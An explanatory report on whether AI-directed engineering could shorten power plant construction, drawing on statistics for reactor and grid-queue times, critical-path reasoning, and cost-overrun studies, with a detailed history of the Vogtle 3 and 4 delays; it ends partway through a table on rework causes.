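# Could AI-directed engineering shorten the time it takes to build power plants?

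## How a power plant gets built and what AI might direct

In AI-directed engineering, AI systems make most of the decisions about design, paperwork, planning and site work, whether people or robots do the physical tasks. Whether this could shorten the time it takes to build power plants matters to forecasts of AI, because a growing AI project needs electricity on an industrial scale. The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI and its partners plan to train new models, should draw 1.2 gigawatts at peak, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). That is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that electricity now limits American computing capacity more than anything else, including chips.

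An AI developer short of power has reason to use its models to speed up plant construction, but forecasts differ on how much that would help. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how AI might speed up physical production, estimates that AI instructing human workers could raise output very roughly tenfold before robots take over much of the work. The CSIS analysts give reason for doubt: a gas plant can be built in as little as a year, but a developer who ordered turbines in 2025 could hardly expect power before 2030, because manufacturers had years of earlier orders to fill. Both could be right, since better instructions would speed up construction crews but wouldn't shorten the wait for turbines unless AI directed the turbine factory too.

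### Two clocks

Project time runs from the decision to build until the first commercial sale or use of power. Construction time starts later, with the main site works, and ends at commercial operation. The *Glossary of Terms in PRIS Reports*, which accompanies the International Atomic Energy Agency's reactor database, defines the start of a reactor's construction as the first major pour of concrete for the base of the reactor building.

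Construction can take much less time than the whole project. *Delivering the Energy Transition* (Gorgian), a brief from the US power industry's research institute EPRI, estimates that a solar farm takes two to four years to develop and one to two years to build. At either end of those ranges, construction is a third of the total, so an AI that halved construction time would shorten the project by only a sixth.

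Both clocks also include lead time, which is the time from ordering a piece of equipment to its delivery, including the wait for a place in the factory's queue. Manufacturing may take only a small part of the lead time.

### Before the site work

Most large plants begin with a utility's long-range planning, in which the company works out how much power it will need and picks a technology. In Gorgian's generalised project, the work then splits into parallel tracks. Engineers evaluate a site and take the design from concept to detail, while others pursue permits, finance, contracts, equipment, land and water rights, and a grid connection.

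A combined-cycle plant, which uses the exhaust heat of a gas turbine to drive a steam turbine, has to be within reach of a gas pipeline and a power line. *Natural Gas Generators*, a textbook chapter on powering large loads, lists the studies needed for the permits: soil, archaeology, wildlife, stormwater and air quality. The branch connecting the plant to the pipeline is a small separate project that involves a route study, an agreement with the pipeline's operator, permits, design, trenching and welding. A different contractor can build it. Panda Power, a US developer, arranged the gas, water and grid links to its new plants separately from the main building contract, according to ENR's *Panda Power constructing large combined cycle powerplants*.

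A large reactor needs much more preparation. Power Magazine's *Solid Leadership and Experience Are Keys to Successful Nuclear Plant Construction Projects* describes years of forecasting demand, studying feasibility, assessing environmental effects, and choosing a design and contract before anyone breaks ground. The site must have cooling water and a road or waterway that can take oversized components. The applicant also writes a safety analysis report to show the regulator that the design is safe and, in the two-step US process, waits for a construction permit before starting to build the reactor. Meanwhile, engineers can model the site. IAEA's *Construction Technologies for Nuclear Power Plants* (2011) recommends a three-dimensional model of every permanent and temporary structure, including trenches and utility pipes, so that planners can find clashes before building.

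Solar farms need little new engineering, and much of the early work is commercial. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the developer finds land, negotiates with its owner, applies for permits and a grid connection, and raises the money; a contractor then handles engineering, buys the panels and other equipment, and builds the farm. The developer also needs a buyer for the electricity. Battery projects go through much the same steps, from site control to electricity sales, as shown in the developer's chart *Battery Energy Storage System (BESS) Development Phases*. Gorgian says grid connection and permitting tend to set a solar project's schedule, and installing panels faster would not shorten either step. The permitting problems for solar include opposition from rural neighbours.

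Financing links these tracks. Companies usually release funds phase by phase, and the IAEA's guidance on managing nuclear projects places the order for long-lead equipment in the definition phase, before the company releases funds for execution. Ordering early saves time, but if the permit never comes, the developer owns a very expensive turbine or pressure vessel and has no site for it. How much permitting and procurement overlap therefore depends partly on who will take that risk. This is speculative, but an AI that predicted permit decisions well might make lenders more willing to take it, which would save time without making any task faster.

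Connecting a plant to the grid is a separate procedure. In the United States, according to Works in Progress, the grid operator first simulates how the new plant would change power flows at peak demand and prices the upgrades that the network would need. If the developer accepts the price, the operator works out the physical connection and gives a second quote. The two sides then sign an agreement, and the utility starts building the upgrades. Each study assumes that the projects ahead in the queue will be built, so when one withdraws, the operator may have to redo the studies for those behind it. Software could run the simulations faster, which would shorten the delays caused by restudies, but it could not stop developers from withdrawing.

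### On the site

Civil works come first. Crews level and drain the site, build roads, excavate, and lay foundations. Erection follows, when crews set the heavy equipment in place and connect it with pipes and cables. During commissioning, the finished plant is tested and started up until it is allowed to run commercially.

At a combined-cycle plant, crews lay foundations and then erect the heat-recovery steam generator, the large boiler that captures the turbine's exhaust heat. The turbines have usually passed acceptance tests at the factory before they ship. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on the development and commissioning of new combined cycle gas turbine* (2019) divides the last stage into checks by the construction team, a formal turnover to the commissioning team, tests of individual systems, and then hot tests of the whole plant. This stage includes pressure tests, control-logic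 checks, synchronisation with the grid and emissions tests, and *Natural Gas Generators* normally allows two to four months for it.

Before construction officially starts, reactor builders stabilise the soil, assemble a very heavy crane and lay out hard-standing, possibly hectares of it, where crews put together modules weighing many tons, according to the IAEA's 2011 report. The report also advises having equipment on site about six months before its installation date and warns against just-in-time delivery. A planner with better delivery forecasts could perhaps shorten this buffer, but a wrong forecast could leave a large workforce idle.

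After workers pour the first concrete, the milestones on an IAEA lecture chart include setting the reactor vessel, a cold hydrostatic test, hot functional tests, fuel loading and commercial operation. The cold test uses high-pressure water to find leaks in the piping. In the hot tests, operators bring the plant to working temperature and pressure without nuclear fuel. The World Association of Nuclear Operators typically reviews a new unit after the hot tests and one to two months before fuel loading, according to its *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025). After fuel loading, the plant reaches its first chain reaction, connects to the grid and begins a period of trial operation. The trial ends when the contractors hand the plant to its owner and the owner declares it commercial. The reactor sends power to the grid during the trial, so a customer who urgently needs electricity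 may care more about the connection date than the start of commercial operation.

Building a solar farm with batteries means repeating the same small job many times. Crews drive posts, attach racks and panels, install inverters and battery containers, and run cable to a substation. The farm is built in nearly identical, mostly independent blocks, so one crew can test a finished block while another is still driving posts elsewhere on the site.

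That kind of overlap is also possible in building a reactor, though it is harder to find. Crews can excavate for the reactor while they prepare the rest of the site. At Leningrad 2-2 in Russia, the construction team lowered large components through a temporary opening in the roof of the unfinished reactor building, and welded all four loops of the coolant system in parallel, which saved 19 days according to NucNet's *New techniques undermining common argument that nuclear plants take too long* (2023). Planners can also prepare for commissioning years ahead, and the IAEA advises them to start early in design. The tests themselves leave much less room for overlap because their order matters. For example, crews check the pipes for leaks before they load fuel.

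### The critical path

A plant's opening date depends on the critical path, the longest chain of dependent tasks in the project. *Ten Best Practices*, a scheduling guide from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), notes that this chain determines the earliest completion date. Because so many tracks run side by side, most of the work is not on the critical path. Those tasks have float, meaning that they can slip by some amount without delaying the finish.

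In a hypothetical gas plant project, the developer orders the turbine on the first day, and the factory delivers it 36 months later. Meanwhile, the developer spends 8 months getting permits, and a contractor then spends 12 months on foundations, which are ready at month 20. Assembly and testing require both the turbine and the foundations and take another 12 months, so the plant opens at month 48. If AI halved the time for permits and foundations, the foundations would be ready at month 10 but would sit unused for 26 months until the turbine arrived, and the plant would still open at month 48.

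Shortening the turbine's lead time helps up to a point. If it falls by 20 months, the turbine arrives at month 16, before the foundations are ready, so the plant opens only 16 months sooner. Planners constantly face this problem, and GAO's *Confirming That the Critical Path Is Valid* advises them to watch near-critical chains of tasks because a small change can make one of them determine the completion date. For the same reason, planners can't simply add together the time saved at separate stages.

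Permits would matter a good deal in this example if the lender refused to pay for a turbine until they were issued. The order would then go in at month 8 and the plant would open at month 56. Halving the permit time would open the plant four months sooner. Persuading the lender to fund the order on day one would open it eight months sooner, without anyone working faster. Estimating how much project time AI saves by halving a task therefore also requires knowing what was waiting for that task.

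### What AI might direct

AI could enter this process at three depths, and each reaches different stages.

In the most limited form of AI direction, AI drafts and checks documents such as permit applications, safety analysis reports, drawings, contracts and grid studies, while people decide what to build and sign what goes out. This applies to most of the work before ground-breaking and some of the work after it, since construction sites also need inspection records and turnover packages. The regulator still decides on the application, and may use AI to read it sooner, but the applicant cannot make the regulator do so.

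AI-directed human labour comes next, with people doing the physical work under plans and instructions from AI. Forethought imagines workers wearing cameras and microphones while an AI advises each of them in real time and adjusts the whole plan as it tracks what everyone does. On a plant site, this might leave fewer crews idle waiting for parts and reduce rework, which is work done again because the design changed or the first attempt failed inspection. The project would still need to find human welders.

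At the deepest level, AI also controls robots and begins to replace craft labour, meaning the skilled welders, electricians and pipefitters on the site. The end point is full automation, where AI and robots do all the mental and physical work. Some waits would remain even then, because concrete needs time to harden and the law fixes the length of notice periods. AI-directed engineering, as defined at the start, covers both this level and AI-directed human labour. It doesn't include AI that only drafts, since people still make the decisions.

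In late 2026, AI that drafts and checks documents is in commercial use. Robots that do single jobs, such as placing solar panels, and planning software that assists site managers are in limited use, but people still run the sites, and nobody has fully automated the construction of a power plant.

### One plant sooner, or more plants a year

Finishing each power plant sooner doesn't necessarily increase the number the world can build in a year. Suppose factories make enough turbines for 50 gas plants a year, and each plant takes two years from turbine delivery to first power. If AI cuts that time to one year, every plant opens a year earlier, and the world gets a one-time gain of 50 plants. After that, 50 plants open each year, as before, because the factories still make the same number of turbines.

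Whether faster site work raises the number of plants finished each year depends on which input is scarce. If labour is scarce, a crew that finishes in one year instead of two can start another plant, so the yearly total rises until turbines run short. More factory capacity also shortens individual projects, because it shortens the queue that makes up much of the lead time.

A single rich buyer can also get power sooner without adding to the total supply of generating equipment. Works in Progress reports that when xAI's Memphis data centre came online in 2024, it could draw only eight megawatts from the grid, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines on site. According to CSIS, these were rented, road-portable machines that cost far more to run per unit of power than a large combined-cycle plant. They gave xAI power quickly but left fewer machines for others to rent, and there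 would not have been enough for ten companies to do the same in the same month. A forecast of how far one AI project could pull ahead of its rivals can count this gain in full, but a forecast of AI growth across the whole economy has to account for how fast turbine factories can expand.

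## Statistics on how long power plants take

Records of finished plants give a baseline for estimating how much time AI might save, since people directed all of those projects. No single dataset gives both construction time and total time, including preparation, for every kind of plant. The best record for reactors starts at first concrete, so it leaves out the years of preparation. The best American record for gas, solar, wind and batteries starts when a developer applies to connect to the grid, but it doesn't include the date when work on the site began.

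### Reactors

The IAEA's *Nuclear Power Reactors in the World* (2025), a yearbook based on reports from member states, gives the number of reactors connected to the grid in each period since 1991 and their median construction time. Construction time here ends at grid connection, slightly before commercial operation. Among the reactors connected in 2024, Zhangzhou 1 in China began commercial operation about five weeks after connection, and Barakah 4 in the United Arab Emirates did so after five and a half months.

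The world median construction time was 82 months for reactors connected to the grid in 1991–95 and 121 months in 1996–2000. It fell to 59 months in 2001–05, then rose unevenly to 91 months in 2016–20 and 102 months in the latest column. That column is labelled 2021 to 2024 but seems to stop at the end of 2023, because it counts only 17 reactors and the yearbook lists 23 connections in those years. The yearbook's dates for the six reactors connected in 2024 give a median of 114 months, with a range from 61 at Zhangzhou 1 to 204 at Flamanville 3 in France. Three more reactors joined the grid in 2025. The fastest took 62 months (Zhangzhou 2) and the slowest 163 (Rajasthan 7 in India), according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026).

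The world median depends heavily on which countries are finishing reactors, so it is not a reliable measure of how well the industry builds. China, Japan and South Korea connected 14 of the 20 reactors in 2001–05, when the median was lowest, but only 8 of the 17 in the latest column.

Stalled projects distort the figures too. One Argentine reactor took 396 months, or 33 years. Manasyan, in *Nuclear reactors in operation since 2010*, says Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee was started in 1973 and completed in 2016, more than 42 years later. The IAEA table gives 250 months (about 21 years) for the same reactor, the only American one connected in 2016–20, presumably because it excludes years when work had stopped. Medians reduce this distortion, but not when a country has finished only one or two reactors.

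### American projects in the grid queue

For other kinds of plant, the fullest American record comes from the queues for grid connection. *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025) combines the queues of 56 grid operators and utilities, which together cover about 97% of the country's generating capacity. The median time from a project's application to its commercial operation was 22 months for projects that opened in 2008, 36 months for 2015 and 55 months for 2024.

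Larger projects take longer. Among those that opened between 2010 and 2024, the median time was 18 months for projects under 5 megawatts, 49 months for those of 100 to 200 megawatts, and 56 months for anything bigger. For an AI developer who wants a gigawatt, 56 months is therefore the relevant starting point. That figure leaves out some early work, because federal rules now require developers to control 90% of the site before they apply.

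The sample includes opening dates for only 72% of the operating plants, and 55% of the 2024 sample comes from Texas, where connections are quicker than in most of the country. It also excludes plants that serve a customer directly, without a connection to the transmission grid. This omission matters here because AI companies have turned to on-site generation to avoid the queue.

The wait times also cover only projects that were completed. Rand and colleagues found that, of the capacity that applied for a grid connection between 2000 and 2019, 13% was operating by the end of 2024 and 77% had withdrawn. Even among projects that signed a connection agreement between 2000 and 2021, 36% later withdrew. If AI helped weak projects get completed, the country could get more plants while the median wait went up.

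Newer figures show that the wait is still long but may have started to shrink. The American Public Power Association, summarising the laboratory's 2026 edition, puts the median for projects completed in 2025 at more than five years. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026), from the laboratory's data partner, reports a median of 5.5 years for 2025 and 4.8 years for the first half of 2026. It also reports that projects now withdraw after a median of 21 months, down from 35 in 2025, and credits a federal reform that groups applications into batches and requires larger deposits. The reform is a less convincing explanation for the faster openings, because a typical plant that opened in early 2026 had applied in about 2021, before the reform existed. A different mix of regions or project sizes could account for part of the improvement.

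### Gas, solar and wind construction

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) asks developers when they expect each plant to open and whether it is in planning, permitting, construction or testing. Anyone could use the dates when a project changes status to calculate how long construction took, but those dates can be badly wrong.

*The devil is in the details*, from SynMax, a company that tracks energy projects by satellite, gives the example of a 200-megawatt solar farm in New Mexico. The EIA data listed it as not yet under construction until May 2024, when it appeared as more than half built, and as operating in June. Satellite images showed that crews started on 1 July 2023 and finished the visible work on 28 January 2024. Construction therefore took seven months, although the EIA data implied it took one.

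SynMax describes the five months between the end of visible work and the start of operation as idle time. That may be too strong, since satellite images can't show electrical tests or a dispute over the grid connection. Either way, installing the panels faster would not have shortened this period.

The choice of starting date also matters for gas plants. At the Trumbull Energy Center, a combined-cycle plant in Ohio, contractors cleared the land in March 2023 but did not put up the first structure until late July, according to SynMax's *glean insights from our eia 860m database*. In December 2025 the EIA listed the 900-megawatt plant among those due to open during 2026. On that schedule, construction would take about two and a half to three and a half years if counted from the first structure, and four to five months longer if counted from land clearing. CSIS's figure of as little as a year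 is a best case, and large combined-cycle plants are among the slower gas plants to build.

Developers' plans give a rough check on this single case. The EIA's *Electric generators plan more natural gas-fired capacity after few additions in 2024* reports that in mid-2025 developers planned to add 18.7 gigawatts of combined-cycle capacity by 2028, of which 4.3 gigawatts was already under construction. The developers of the other 14.4 gigawatts therefore expected to take at most three and a half years from first site works to operation. Such plans tend to be optimistic. In January 2024 solar developers told the EIA that they would install more than 36 gigawatts that year, but they installed 31.

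Outside the United States, the evidence on renewable projects is mixed. Gumber and Zana, in *Analysis of Commissioning Timelines of Renewable Energy Projects*, found that the time to bring projects into service had risen over two decades for every renewable technology except offshore wind. Project size, the developer's experience, access to grid infrastructure, policy support and exchange rates affected these timelines. Western Sydney University's *Australian first study reveals renewable energy project lead-times* covers 170 onshore wind and solar projects completed between 2000 and 2023. Lead times there shortened notably overall, although the last step, commissioning, took longer for solar. Australia may differ from the rest of the world, but the solar result suggests that time saved at one stage can be partly lost at the next.

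The table below collects the most usable figures. A dash marks a figure that these datasets do not supply.

| Technology | Construction time | Total project time, or nearest measure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Median of 102 months worldwide and 80 in China, to grid connection | — | IAEA, latest period |
| Gas, combined-cycle | About 2.5 to 3.5 years from first structure at one plant, as scheduled | — | SynMax and EIA |
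| Solar | 1 to 2 years | 3 to 6 years | Gorgian's estimates |
| Wind | — | Among the longest US waits from grid application to operation | Rand and colleagues |
| Batteries, standalone | — | Usually the shortest US wait from grid agreement to operation | Rand and colleagues |
| All US types in the queue | — | Median of 55 months from grid application; 56 for projects above 200 megawatts | Rand and colleagues; the first figure is for 2024, the second for 2010–2024 |

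### How much time passes before site works

The queue data broadly support Gorgian's estimate that two thirds of the time a solar project takes passes before construction starts. For American projects of 20 megawatts or more, the median time from application to a signed connection agreement is around 30 months, and developers have to complete the grid studies before they can build. That is more than half of the 49 to 56 months that projects above 100 megawatts take in total. The comparison is rough because the medians come from different samples, and medians of separate stages don't add up to the median of the whole.

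Construction can't always begin once the agreement is signed. Rand and colleagues found that the median time from agreement to operation grew from 11 months for projects that opened in 2007 to 35 months for those that opened in 2024. Projects got bigger over this period, which accounts for some of the increase, but crews are unlikely to have become three times slower at installing panels and turbines. In California, the typical solar project completed since 2018 took more than four years to start operating after its agreement. The delay came mostly from buying equipment, finding a customer for the electricity, getting permits and waiting for transmission lines. The New Mexico farm, by comparison, took seven months to build.

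If a large solar project takes 56 months from grid application and construction takes 12 to 24 of those months, construction is about 20% to 40% of the total. Robots that halved construction time would save 6 to 12 months. An AI that found a buyer and settled the permits a year sooner could save as much, provided that the grid upgrades were ready.

Texas gives some idea of how much the rules affect the wait. Its main grid operator lets plants connect after lighter studies and cuts their output later if the lines are congested, an approach called "connect and manage". Since 2010, requests there have taken about 23 months on average to reach an agreement, while requests for a similar type of service elsewhere have taken about 35. Developers in both places buy much the same equipment and can hire from the same national labour market, so the one-year difference probably has more to do with procedure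 than with engineering. Other grid operators could adopt the Texas procedure without AI, though faster simulation might save some of the same months under their existing rules.

For nuclear plants, the share of time before site works is harder to determine. The IAEA counts a reactor as planned from the day the applicant applies for a construction licence, but its yearbook gives no median length for that stage. Site selection happens even earlier. The medians above would therefore not reflect any time that AI saved on a safety analysis report before first concrete, even if it shortened the project.

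### Fast and slow countries

Japan has the shortest construction times in the IAEA table. It connected 18 reactors between 1991 and 2010, with median times of 42 to 53 months depending on the period. South Korea was nearly as quick until 2015, with medians of 51 to 61 months. China has connected many more reactors since 2001 and has kept its medians between 59 and 80 months.

The United States and western Europe have been much slower recently. The American reactor in the latest column took 121 months, and Vogtle 4, connected in 2024, took 124 by the yearbook's dates. Finland's newest reactor took 200 months and France's took 204. Europe was faster in the early 1990s, when Britain finished a reactor in 80 months and the three that France connected took a median of 93.

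Averages over a longer period show a similar gap. The American Nuclear Society's *China's nuclear power capacity nearly doubled in 10 years* (2026) reports an average construction time of six years in China and nine years worldwide between 2012 and 2021. Visualizing Energy's *Global nuclear reactor construction starts and duration, 1949-2023* gives a world average of 9.4 years for 2013 to 2022.

Japanese builders repeatedly finished reactors in about four years, so concrete, steel and physics don't force construction to take a decade. The typical schedule is longer than it has to be, and better management could presumably save some of that time. But no country in the table has had a median below 42 months in any period, and that excludes licensing and site preparation. An American builder who matched Zhangzhou 1 would still need about five years to build a reactor, about five years less than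 Vogtle 4 took.

### Why better planning would not close the whole gap

China and the United States differ in wages, repeat orders, supply chains and regulation, so the gap between their construction times is not a good estimate of how much time an excellent manager, human or AI, could save.

Wages seem to explain little of the difference in construction times. Japan built reactors quickly with expensive labour. India, where labour is cheap, has connected 16 reactors to the grid since 1991, and its median construction time was 120 months or more in five of the seven periods.

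Repeat orders are a more likely explanation for China's speed. The EIA reports that China builds reactors in batches of six to ten, standardises their design, licensing and construction, and increasingly makes the main components domestically. The World Nuclear Association also links China's speed to building standardised designs in series. Few other countries have had the chance to do this recently. According to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026), 94% of the reactors started over the past decade had Chinese or Russian designs. India's record shows that a steady stream of projects isn't enough by itself to make construction fast.

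Exported reactors help separate the builder's effect on construction time from the country's. In Pakistan, where Chinese companies have built reactors, the median construction times for the last two periods were 67 and 70 months, compared with 68 and 80 in China. The Korean-supplied reactors in the United Arab Emirates took about 98 to 104 months, while the medians in South Korea over the same years were 103 and 124. With only a handful of reactors, this evidence is suggestive at best, but suppliers seem to build about as fast abroad as at home. If so, the supplier's design, factories and experienced staff matter more than the host country's wages or regulator. That would be moderately good news for AI-directed engineering, because a supplier's methods are easier to copy than a country's institutions, although its factories are not.

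South Korea also became slower at building reactors despite its experience. Its median construction time rose from 56 months in 2011–15 to 103 in 2016–20 and 124 in the latest period. Manasyan shows the same change in individual reactors. Shin-Kori 1 and 2 took roughly four and a half to five years, while Saeul 1 and 2, finished a few years later, took seven to ten. The country's wages and industrial base can't have changed enough in so short a time to explain a doubling.

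Regulation probably explains more of the gap in total project time than of the gap in construction time. Visualizing Energy attributes longer American schedules partly to licences, environmental assessments and public consultations. Much of this work happens before the first concrete is poured, so it lengthens the project without affecting the IAEA's median construction times. Regulation adds to construction time only when an approval or a rule change delays work that has already started.

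Comparing reactors within one country removes some of these differences. *China's Impressive Rate of Nuclear Construction*, by the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power, covers five reactors of Chinese design completed in China between 2022 and January 2024. They took between just under five and just over seven years. The yearbook includes a more closely matched pair, Fangchenggang 4 and Zhangzhou 1, which both use the HPR1000 design and joined the grid in 2024. Fangchenggang 4 took 88 months and Zhangzhou 1 took 61, which is 31% less.

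That saving of around two years is a more defensible guess at what better execution can achieve than the five-year gap between China and the United States. But planning doesn't explain all of it, because Zhangzhou 1 started almost three years later, when Chinese builders knew the design better and their suppliers had made more of its parts.

How much time AI could save in a country that builds slowly depends on what builders gain from repetition. Part of the gain is information, including finished drawings, a work sequence without clashes, and a list of the mistakes made last time. AI might give builders much of this information for their first reactor, when they would usually have it only by the fifth. The rest of the gain is physical, including welders who have practised the same joint and factories already set up to make the large forgings. National statistics don't show how much each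 part contributes, because countries that built in series acquired the knowledge, the crews and the factories together.

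## Histories of late projects: rework, labour and start-up testing

Records of individual projects show more about the causes of delays than national statistics do, because investigators could trace a delay to a drawing, a weld or a missing part. The fullest records come from American reactors.

### Where the extra money went

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) traces the rising cost of American reactors to particular parts of the work. It uses a Department of Energy database that divides the cost of a standard Westinghouse reactor into 61 accounts, such as the turbine generator or field supervision, and compares costs in 1976 with those in 1987. Each account's contribution is its cost increase divided by the increase in the plant's total cost.

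Indirect costs, which support construction, accounted for 72% of the increase. They were mainly for engineering offices, site supervisors, temporary buildings, and payroll taxes and insurance. Materials, equipment and the labour to install them accounted for the other 28%. The reactor was the same model throughout. In 1988, the database's compilers suggested that engineers kept changing designs to meet new safety rules, and that crews had to rebuild work that no longer matched the drawings or that clashed with something already in place. Much of the extra engineering consisted of analysing, documenting and checking, which AI can now help with.

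Eash-Gates and colleagues also measured how much material workers installed per hour, mainly on the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete shell around the reactor. Between 1976 and 1987 the hourly rate fell by 40% for steel and 50% for concrete, far more than in American construction generally. At two recent projects, Vogtle in Georgia and V.C. Summer in South Carolina, crews installed steel three to four times more slowly than the industry's cost guidelines assumed, and concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly. Both sites used prefabricated wall modules that should have raised productivity.

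In interviews from the earlier building boom, craft labourers said 75% of their scheduled hours were unproductive, mostly because tools and materials were missing, work areas were overcrowded, or managers had booked crews from different trades into the same space. That figure is old and probably too pessimistic for a site today, but if it still held, an AI planner that raised productive time from 25% to 50% would double a crew's output without hiring anyone.

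The study also modelled a future scenario in which builders automate concrete work and better plan the delivery of reinforcing steel. In that scenario, the containment building would cost 34% less than in 2017. It would still cost 30% more than in 1976 because the newer design uses much more material.

### From extra cost to lost time

Cost data can show where a project needed extra work, but not whether that work delayed the plant. Paying a hundred engineers to revise drawings that nobody needs yet is expensive but doesn't delay the project, whereas one missing valve can stop a test. Delay also raises indirect costs, because the project has to pay its supervisors for every extra month. For both reasons, we can't use the 72% figure to work out how much time AI could save by taking over engineering and supervision.

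Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, used the same database to model both cost and time. They compared a well-run reactor project of 1987, built in 72 months, with a typical one, built in 98. The causes rank very differently by cost than by time.

| Cause | Share of extra cost | Share of the extra 26 months |
|---|---|---|
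| Rework | 48% | 32% |
| Low site productivity | 30% | 32% |
| Late supplies | 4% | 36% |
| Financing | 18% | — |

The 36% for late supplies is softer than it looks. To estimate the delay from rework and low productivity, Forsyth and colleagues used a formula from Idaho National Laboratory:

$$\frac{T_{new}}{T_{base}} = 0.3 \times \frac{R}{p} + 0.7$$

Here *T* is construction time, *R* is the amount of work including rework, and *p* is labour productivity, all relative to the well-run project. They set *R* at 1.327, and *p* at 0.75 because crews at Vogtle had been spending 1.3 to 1.4 hours on each hour of planned work. The formula then gives about 89 months, 17 more than the well-run project. The remaining nine months were counted as late supplies because the model included no other cause, so delay from a strike or a lawsuit would have been counted the same way.

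According to this formula, labour hours affect only 30% of construction time, so doubling productivity on a well-run site would shorten construction by just 15%. The formula is a rough guide because it comes from a modelling exercise across several reactor designs, in which 5.4 times as many labour hours took about 2.2 times as long. It makes sense that construction time would grow more slowly than labour hours, because managers often handle extra work by adding crews.

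Researchers disagree about whether repetition helps. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs rose as American companies repeated a design, and for three of the four standard designs they examined, the first plant was the cheapest. But Forsyth and colleagues cite earlier work by Komanoff, who found that cost and construction time both fell by 7% each time an engineering firm doubled the number of reactors it had built. Both findings could be right, since a firm can improve while new rules and falling productivity make the whole industry slower.

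### Vogtle 3 and 4

The best-documented recent case is Vogtle 3 and 4, the first reactors American companies built from scratch in three decades. Both are AP1000s, a Westinghouse design that relies heavily on large prefabricated modules. When regulators approved the project in 2012, the first unit was due to enter service in 2016, according to NucNet's *New US nuclear plant reaches first criticality* (2024). Workers poured the first structural concrete for Unit 3 in March 2013 and for Unit 4 that November.

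Georgia Power's nuclear project started too early. Fortune's *Georgia Power nuclear power revival arrives 7 years late* (2023) cites a Department of Energy report which found that work began with incomplete designs and that managers repeatedly failed to schedule tasks realistically. Changes were also slow because some needed permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which handled 195 requests to amend the licences over the life of the project.

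The modules caused trouble from the start. A factory made steel sections, contractors welded them into larger units on site, and cranes lifted these into place. Reuters Events' *Vogtle’s troubles bring US nuclear challenge into focus*, drawing on the same department's findings, describes modules arriving late, incomplete or both. Nuclear Plant Journal (2014) reported that in early 2014 the owners still expected to have both reactors running by the end of 2018.

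In 2016 a new construction contractor, Fluor, tried to speed up the work. From July to December the project advanced by an average of 0.7% a month, according to ENR's *Plan to accelerate Georgia nuclear power project failed badly*. At that rate the whole job would have taken twelve years. The Georgia utility regulator's two monitors, the analyst Steven Roetger and the engineer William Jacobs, testified that the contractors still had no fully integrated schedule, roughly five years after the regulator's staff began asking for one. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported the monitors' complaints about idle time, late starts and workers leaving early.

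Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in March 2017. Southern Nuclear, a sister company of main owner Georgia Power, took over the project, and Bechtel later ran construction.

As crews began testing Unit 3, they discovered faults that had built up unnoticed over years. The monitors listed these in detail in *Public Disclosure Direct Testimony* (Roetger and Jacobs, 2021). In November 2020 workers began repairing voids in the concrete around a water tank on the roof. In December inspectors recorded about 600 places where electrical cables ran too close together. By March 2021 the spent fuel pool was leaking, and Southern Nuclear stopped work across the site for a day to press contractors on quality.

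Managers kept underestimating how much work remained. In mid-December 2020 they expected to start hot functional tests in five weeks, but the tests started after eighteen. In May 2021 the company forecast commercial operation for 18 January 2022, which proved more than 18 months too early.

Jacobs testified that many chains of tasks at Vogtle Unit 3 were by then within hours of becoming the critical path, the chain that determines the completion date, according to ENR's *Vogtle monitors nuke project may not complete until 2024*. He listed eight of them, and the critical path changed from day to day as a result. An AI that finished one chain a month early would have moved up the completion date by only hours unless it also sped up the others.

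S&P Global reported that faults found during start-up in 2023 delayed Unit 3's opening, first to May or June and then to July. Unit 3 entered commercial operation on 31 July 2023, and Unit 4 followed at the end of April 2024.

### How the second unit compared

The same companies built Unit 4 beside Unit 3 to the same design, so comparing the two is a rare chance to see what a team gains from repeating a job.

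| | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First structural concrete | March 2013 | November 2013 |
| Length of hot functional tests | At least 75 days, by the monitors' forecast in June 2021 | 42 days |
| First chain reaction | 6 March 2023 | 14 February 2024 |
| Commercial operation | 31 July 2023 | End of April 2024 |
| First chain reaction to commercial operation | Nearly 5 months | 2.5 months |
| Direct inspection by the NRC | 34,400 hours | 19,100 hours |

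Testing clearly went better on Unit 4. Georgia Power's *Twenty-ninth Semi-annual Vogtle Construction Monitoring Report* (2023) attributes the shorter hot tests to lessons from Unit 3, including better procedures and the use of an auxiliary boiler. This is the company's account, but the dates support it.

Overall, though, Unit 4 was no faster. It started eight months after Unit 3 and finished nine months after it, probably partly because the two units shared a workforce. Even when it was clear what to do on Unit 4, the work had to wait for electricians and others who were still repairing Unit 3.

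*Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience* (Spangler, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that the first four Chinese AP1000s took almost as long to build as Vogtle. China had been building reactors continuously, so a shortage of experienced workers can't fully explain Vogtle's delays, and the new design must have caused many of them.

The next series of Chinese AP1000s and variants reached construction milestones in 48% less time on average. Most of those plants were unfinished when the study was done, so the saving could still shrink. For this series, the Chinese builders had a more mature design and experienced crews and suppliers.

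Spangler and colleagues project that the next three two-reactor AP1000 plants in the United States could take 7, 6 and 5.5 years to build. They call these projections academic and say they depend on steady building without long gaps.

### What caused the rework

Rework is physical labour, but the mistake behind it is often made at a desk, as happened with some but not all of the faults at Vogtle. The table gives the repair costs that Georgia Power had reported by mid-2021 for five problems on Unit 3, with the monitors' view of the delay.

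| Problem | Main origin | Cost so far | Effect on the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks in the spent fuel pool and transfer canal | Defective or damaged welds | $3.4 million | None yet |
| Cables too close together | Poor enforcement of construction standards | $3.3 million | Delayed the hot tests |
| Coolant pump cabling | Unworkable cable choice and installation errors | $2.2 million | On the critical path for a time, but no delay by itself |
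| Voids in roof-tank concrete | Faulty concrete work | $0.6 million | None yet |
| Sampling system for reactor coolant | Clashing pipes, bad welds and lost documents | $0.3 million | Pushed forecast opening to March 2022 |

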